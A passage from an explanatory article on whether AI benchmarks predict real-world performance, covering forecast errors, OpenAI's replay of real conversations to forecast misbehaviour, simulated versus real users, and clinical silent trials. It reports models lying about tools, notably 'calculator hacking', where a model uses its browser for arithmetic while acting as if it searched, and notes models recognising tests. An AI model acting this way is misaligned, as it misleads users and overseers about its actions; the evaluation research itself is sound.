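The company could remove the false effect in this example by comparing strong teams only with other strong teams. But it may not know which teams are strong, or the teams with the hardest projects may choose the best model, which would make that model look worse than it is. Sellers can add to the problem by publishing accurate but selective results, such as tracking ten customers and reporting only the two that improved most.

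### Forecasts that were too low

Benchmarks have sometimes been a better guide than people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

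| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
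| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd attributes some of his own errors to the way scores rise. In the formula above, equal steps in capability don't produce equal steps in the score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that gains two units of capability at a time could go from 2% to 12%, then 50%, then 88%. Someone who drew a straight line through the first two scores would expect 22% next. A low score on a new benchmark can therefore be a very poor guide to how soon models will do well on it.

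The first three rows show only that people underestimated future test scores. The last two rows are closer to real use, but they don't prove that the scores predicted it. Revenue and scores both rose over the same period, but so did many other things, such as the number of companies that had heard of the products. Revenue also measures what customers paid, which may differ from how much they benefited.

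Mathematics provides better evidence. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and work that needed new ideas. In this case, a sharp rise in a benchmark score was a good predictor of what models would soon do outside the benchmark. The outcome is also unusually clear, even if slow to check, because mathematicians can judge a proof without knowing whether it will be useful.

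Forecasters did better on the economy as a whole. Todd and most of the others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point, and there haven't been any.

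## Test designs meant to predict use better

Researchers have proposed many tests meant to predict performance in use better than ordinary benchmarks do. For someone buying or releasing a model, a new test is an improvement only if it forecasts some outcome in use better than the test it replaces. Few researchers have made that comparison. In the most thorough attempt, OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave and then checked the forecasts against real conversations.

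### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take ChatGPT conversations from a model already in use, pick users' messages at random and delete everything after each one. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and an automatic grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tools. The share of replies with each problem is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations.

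They compared the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with two alternatives. One was Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test that uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 categories. The other was to assume that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

| Alternative | Categories in which the replay was more accurate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |
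| Assuming no change | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

The replay also predicted better than Challenging Prompts whether a problem would become more or less common. Across three releases, it got the direction right in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for Challenging Prompts. But it didn't clearly beat assuming no change, which requires no testing.

Williams and colleagues note that the replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong in those categories, and nobody knows in advance which categories they will be.

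The forecasts correlated with the real rates at 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale) across three releases. Much of that agreement arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

Even the win over Challenging Prompts is somewhat fragile. The p-value was 0.13 for the forecasts the team registered before the release, 0.006 after it revised them post-release without looking at the real rates, and 0.047 after it had seen those rates and corrected some errors. Williams and colleagues say the final result shouldn't count as confirmation.

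The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they think was the main cause, but only forecasts for later releases can show whether the fix worked.

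The replay largely solves the problem of test recognition. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it labeled 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conversations in each group of ordinary tests.

The same grader scores the replays and the real conversations, so if it misses a kind of lie in both, the forecast will still look accurate. Like other safety tests, the replay can also miss failures that are too rare to appear in its sample.

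Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions may explain some of the weekly variation, but it still suggests that testers should replay the most recent conversations they have.

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent may need files or websites that have changed since. The researchers tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using another model to imitate the agent's tools. They gave that model the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. When a third model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without this information. The imitations closely resembled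 real sessions, but the researchers still have to compare forecasts for a new agent with its later behavior.

### Who can use the conversations

Privacy limits what this design can cover and who can use it. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models. It also left out business customers and chats with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses. Outside researchers can't get the conversations.

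Outsiders can instead replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts made with WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger errors, by a factor of about 37, in the six categories most connected with agents. WildChat can therefore be used to roughly forecast problems in ordinary chat, but it is a poor guide to problems with agents.

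Although companies' private conversations differ, a public collection lets researchers compare their models. Sheahan and Carroll gave the same 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. But they could check forecasts only for OpenAI's models, because they had no data on how the other companies' models behaved in use.

### Building a benchmark with experts

Challenging Prompts also came from real conversations, as OpenAI says many of its older tests did. It was probably a worse guide to behaviour in use than the replay because OpenAI picked prompts that had caused trouble, whereas the replay took messages at random. Real prompts can still be an unrepresentative sample, which is Brunswik's point about sampling situations.

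An organisation without a large store of conversations can write its own test. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, from September 2026, describes a way to do this with little expert time. Experts fill in a form with eight fields, such as who will use the system, what ability the test should measure and what varies between cases. They can also add a few sample prompts. A language model then writes the test from the form.

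The researchers tried this with social workers in US schools, who use chatbots to think of questions that help teachers reflect on a child's behaviour. Six social workers compared prompts from the new method with prompts from a model that had only a short description and three samples, and five preferred the new method. Its prompts also covered 23% of the possible combinations of people, observations and interpretations, compared with 16% for the other prompts.

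A test can describe realistic events from a job and still misrepresent how people use AI in that job. The social workers distinguished events that happen in classrooms from events they would ask a chatbot about. They would never ask one about an emergency, for example. Another prompt concerned a teacher who hadn't helped a child open a snack. This was realistic, but one social worker would look for a wider pattern before asking for advice.

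The method is cheap, with expert fees totaling $540. The researchers paid six experts $30 each to check the form and six, some of them the same people, $60 each for interviews. The field describing who would use the system was one of the quickest to fill in and did the most to make the content realistic.

But this evidence shows only that the method makes prompts more like those in real use. Nobody compared models' scores on the prompts with what happened in schools, so the method has not been shown to predict performance there any better. The same is true of most tests made from people's paid work.

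### Real and simulated users

With a fixed prompt, a model's questions go unanswered. To test a model in conversation, testers can recruit people, which is slow, or have another model play the user. Simulated users cost little and can repeat a test thousands of times, but they behave differently from people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

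The simulated customers were easier for the agent to serve than real people were. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to supply names and order numbers at once, so the agent didn't have to ask. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. When the researchers told one simulator how people behave, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

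The choice of simulator also affects results. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers also ran 18 shopping tasks with people from four countries. The agent succeeded with 39% of the American participants on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated attempts, and with 31% on tasks it had never completed in simulation.

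Some of that second difference is luck. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so tasks with no successes in five attempts are often easier than they look. Luck doesn't explain why the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that testing with a single simulated customer would not have shown.

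These participants were still playing roles, and replacing a simulator with a person doesn't correct errors in automatic grading. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, when the automatic grader marked a conversation as a failure, people judged it a success 70.6% of the time. They judged a third of the conversations it had passed to be failures or only partial successes.

Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, tested whether a more realistic user simulator gives better estimates in conversational search, where people look for information by chatting. A model with ordinary instructions wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. They trained another model on real users' messages until a classifier could no longer tell its messages from those of real users.

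They then looked at cases in which real users' queries had found few relevant passages, and measured search quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary simulator overestimated quality by 0.136. Instructing it to be brief reduced the error to 0.087. The trained simulator's error was 0.014, which could be due to chance. This is one of the few direct demonstrations that a more realistic test gives a more accurate estimate, although it measured the quality of search results, not user satisfaction.

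Realism mattered much less for ranking search systems. Even without a realistic user, the simulator put about 83% of pairs of systems in the same order as official assessors did in one year's data, and about 95% in two other years. An unrealistic simulator may therefore be enough to pick the best of several systems, but it may not show whether that system is good enough. *SimEval-IR* (2026) does find a moderate link between realism and correct ranking. The similarity between a simulator's clicks and real users' clicks explained about 18% of the variance in how well the simulator ranked systems.

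Measures of a simulator's quality can also mislead. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten deliberate faults, such as accepting broken work or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the faults, and their combined scores were higher for the users that accepted broken work. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had chosen the faults to match the three things it measures. When they applied it to six simulators, the simulator that ranked agents best was not the one most like the people it simulated.

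Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many agents, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. This would be much cheaper than using people throughout.

### Repeated runs and scores by task type

Testers can also keep their existing tasks and report results in more detail. If they run each task several times, they can publish both an agent's average success rate and how consistently it succeeds, as Rabanser and colleagues did.

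Repeating tasks leaves fewer runs for new ones. Suppose a tester can do 500 runs, and an agent always succeeds on half of all possible tasks and never on the rest. With 500 different tasks, the standard error of the average is 2.2 percentage points. With 100 tasks run five times each, it is 5 points, because repeating a task gives no information about the others. Five runs also give only a rough idea of consistency. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task will complete it in all five runs about a third of the time.

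There is little evidence on whether results from repeated runs predict performance in real use. The closest comes from Seshadri and colleagues, whose five runs per task with simulated users poorly predicted how the agent would do with people. Repeating a test makes its result more precise but doesn't change any difference between the test and real use.

Publishing a score for each type of task would let buyers weight the scores by their own work, as Gans recommends. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about medicine. Clinicians rated several benchmarks by how much reasoning and image reading each requires, and their ratings differed widely between benchmarks. Questions from the journal *NEJM* required a lot of both, but a model could answer those from *JAMA* using the text alone, so an average of the two scores is a poor guide to how well a model reads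 scans.

Scores for separate task types are noisier than the overall score. If a benchmark has 500 tasks split equally among ten types, the standard error can be as large as 7 points for one type and is at most 2.2 for the whole benchmark. The buyer also has to find out its own mix of tasks. Gans derives the benefit of reweighting from a mathematical model, so the buyer would still have to check whether its reweighted scores predict results better than the plain average does.

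### Open-ended trials in live settings

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving agents a few long, messy tasks in the real world and examining closely what happens. In the first trial, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention.

A trial like this can show that an agent is able to do something benchmarks missed, but not how reliably, because an agent that succeeds only one time in 20 could still succeed on its first attempt. It's also hard to compare models this way, since Apple could change its rules before the next model tries. And live trials can affect outsiders, as the UK AISI incident showed.

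Kapoor and colleagues suggest that such trials could give early warning of abilities that may soon become widespread. To test this, researchers could list the abilities found in each trial, record how long it takes before ordinary users can rely on them, and check whether benchmarks would have given the same warning.

### Staged introduction in medicine

Hospitals can test an AI system on real patients before it affects anyone's care. In a silent trial, the system runs on live data within the hospital's computer systems, but the treating clinicians don't see its predictions. Researchers compare those predictions with what happens to the patients. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) recommends also using silent trials to check whether a system fits a hospital's routines and is safe and fair there.

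*The silent trial* (2022) describes a silent trial of a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney has an obstruction. On earlier data, the model had an AUC of 0.90. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the silent trial, the model's AUC fell to 0.50. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all shifted from the earlier data. After the researchers dealt with these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

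The silent trial revealed a failure that the earlier test had missed, before any clinician relied on the model. But it can't show whether clinicians will act on a prediction or whether patients will benefit. In the Kenyan clinics, for example, clinicians often didn't follow the tool's good advice. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns against treating a system as if it had improved care when it has only run alongside it.

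A system with a good AUC can also produce mostly false alerts. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* reports on a 2026 study of the second version of Epic's sepsis system at several centres. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct, so staff would get roughly three to seven false alerts for every correct one.

Later stages are supposed to catch such problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends six stages for AI that helps doctors choose heart drugs:

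1. Develop and test the model on past data.
2. Test it on data from other places and later periods.
3. Run a silent trial.
4. Study how clinicians use it on a small scale.
5. Run a randomised trial.
6. Monitor it after its introduction.

The order is partly meant to save money, since randomised trials are expensive and *AI as an intervention* recommends running silent trials first. The last stage is the least studied. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models. It also found that researchers run silent trials in widely different ways.

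In *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should only be used to identify models for further study, never to justify deploying them. They point out that some models with top scores have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients.

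The first group supports their view that a high score isn't enough. The second weakens the case for using benchmarks to choose candidates, because a hospital that tested only the top scorers would have missed some useful models. A hospital could set a low cut-off, or first check whether scores on its chosen benchmark are related to benefits to patients.

### How to validate a new test

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that medical benchmarks can and should be checked this way. The same approach works for any test with a measurable outcome. Suppose an online retailer wants to know whether replaying its own customers' messages predicts good service better than a public benchmark does. It could plan the following study.

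| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Share of 500 recent customer messages, picked at random, for which staff judge a model's next reply to be correct |
| Outcome | Share of customers who don't have to contact the retailer again about the same problem within 14 days |
| Sample | 20 models from several companies, with 2,000 customers each |
| Baselines | Score on a public customer-service benchmark; assumption that a new model will do as well as the current one |
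| Improvement | Lower error than each baseline for at least 10 of 12 models, and an average error at least 2 points lower |

The retailer would assign 40,000 customers to models at random, with 2,000 per model. If about 70% of problems get solved, each model's solution rate would have a standard error of about one percentage point. The retailer should drop any plainly unsafe model before the test starts, and it should let customers ask for a person.

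The retailer would use the first eight models to fit a formula that turns each test's score into a forecast of the outcome, much as Williams and colleagues did for Challenging Prompts. The formula is needed because a benchmark score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of customers will get their problem solved. The retailer would then forecast results for the other 12 models and finalize the forecasts before looking at any of those models' outcomes. Because the outcome comes from customers' later behaviour, mistakes by the staff who graded the replies can't make the forecasts look better than they are.

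Comparing correlations wouldn't work well with only 12 models, because an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Counting wins is easier to interpret. If the replay and a baseline were equally good, the replay would win for at least 10 of the 12 models only about 2% of the time, and for at least nine about 7% of the time. These figures assume that the models are independent, which is why they should come from several companies.

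The replay's improvement also has to be large enough to justify the staff time it requires. Grading 10,000 replies at two minutes each would take more than 330 hours. For some retailers, an average improvement of 2 points wouldn't justify that, so each should set its own minimum improvement before seeing the results.

The replay might predict better than the public benchmark but no better than the assumption of no change, as happened at OpenAI. The retailer could then ignore the benchmark, but would have no good reason to pay for the replay as a forecast. If the replay predicted better than both, the retailer could use it to choose its next model, but would need to repeat the study when a new generation of models arrived or its customers' requests changed.
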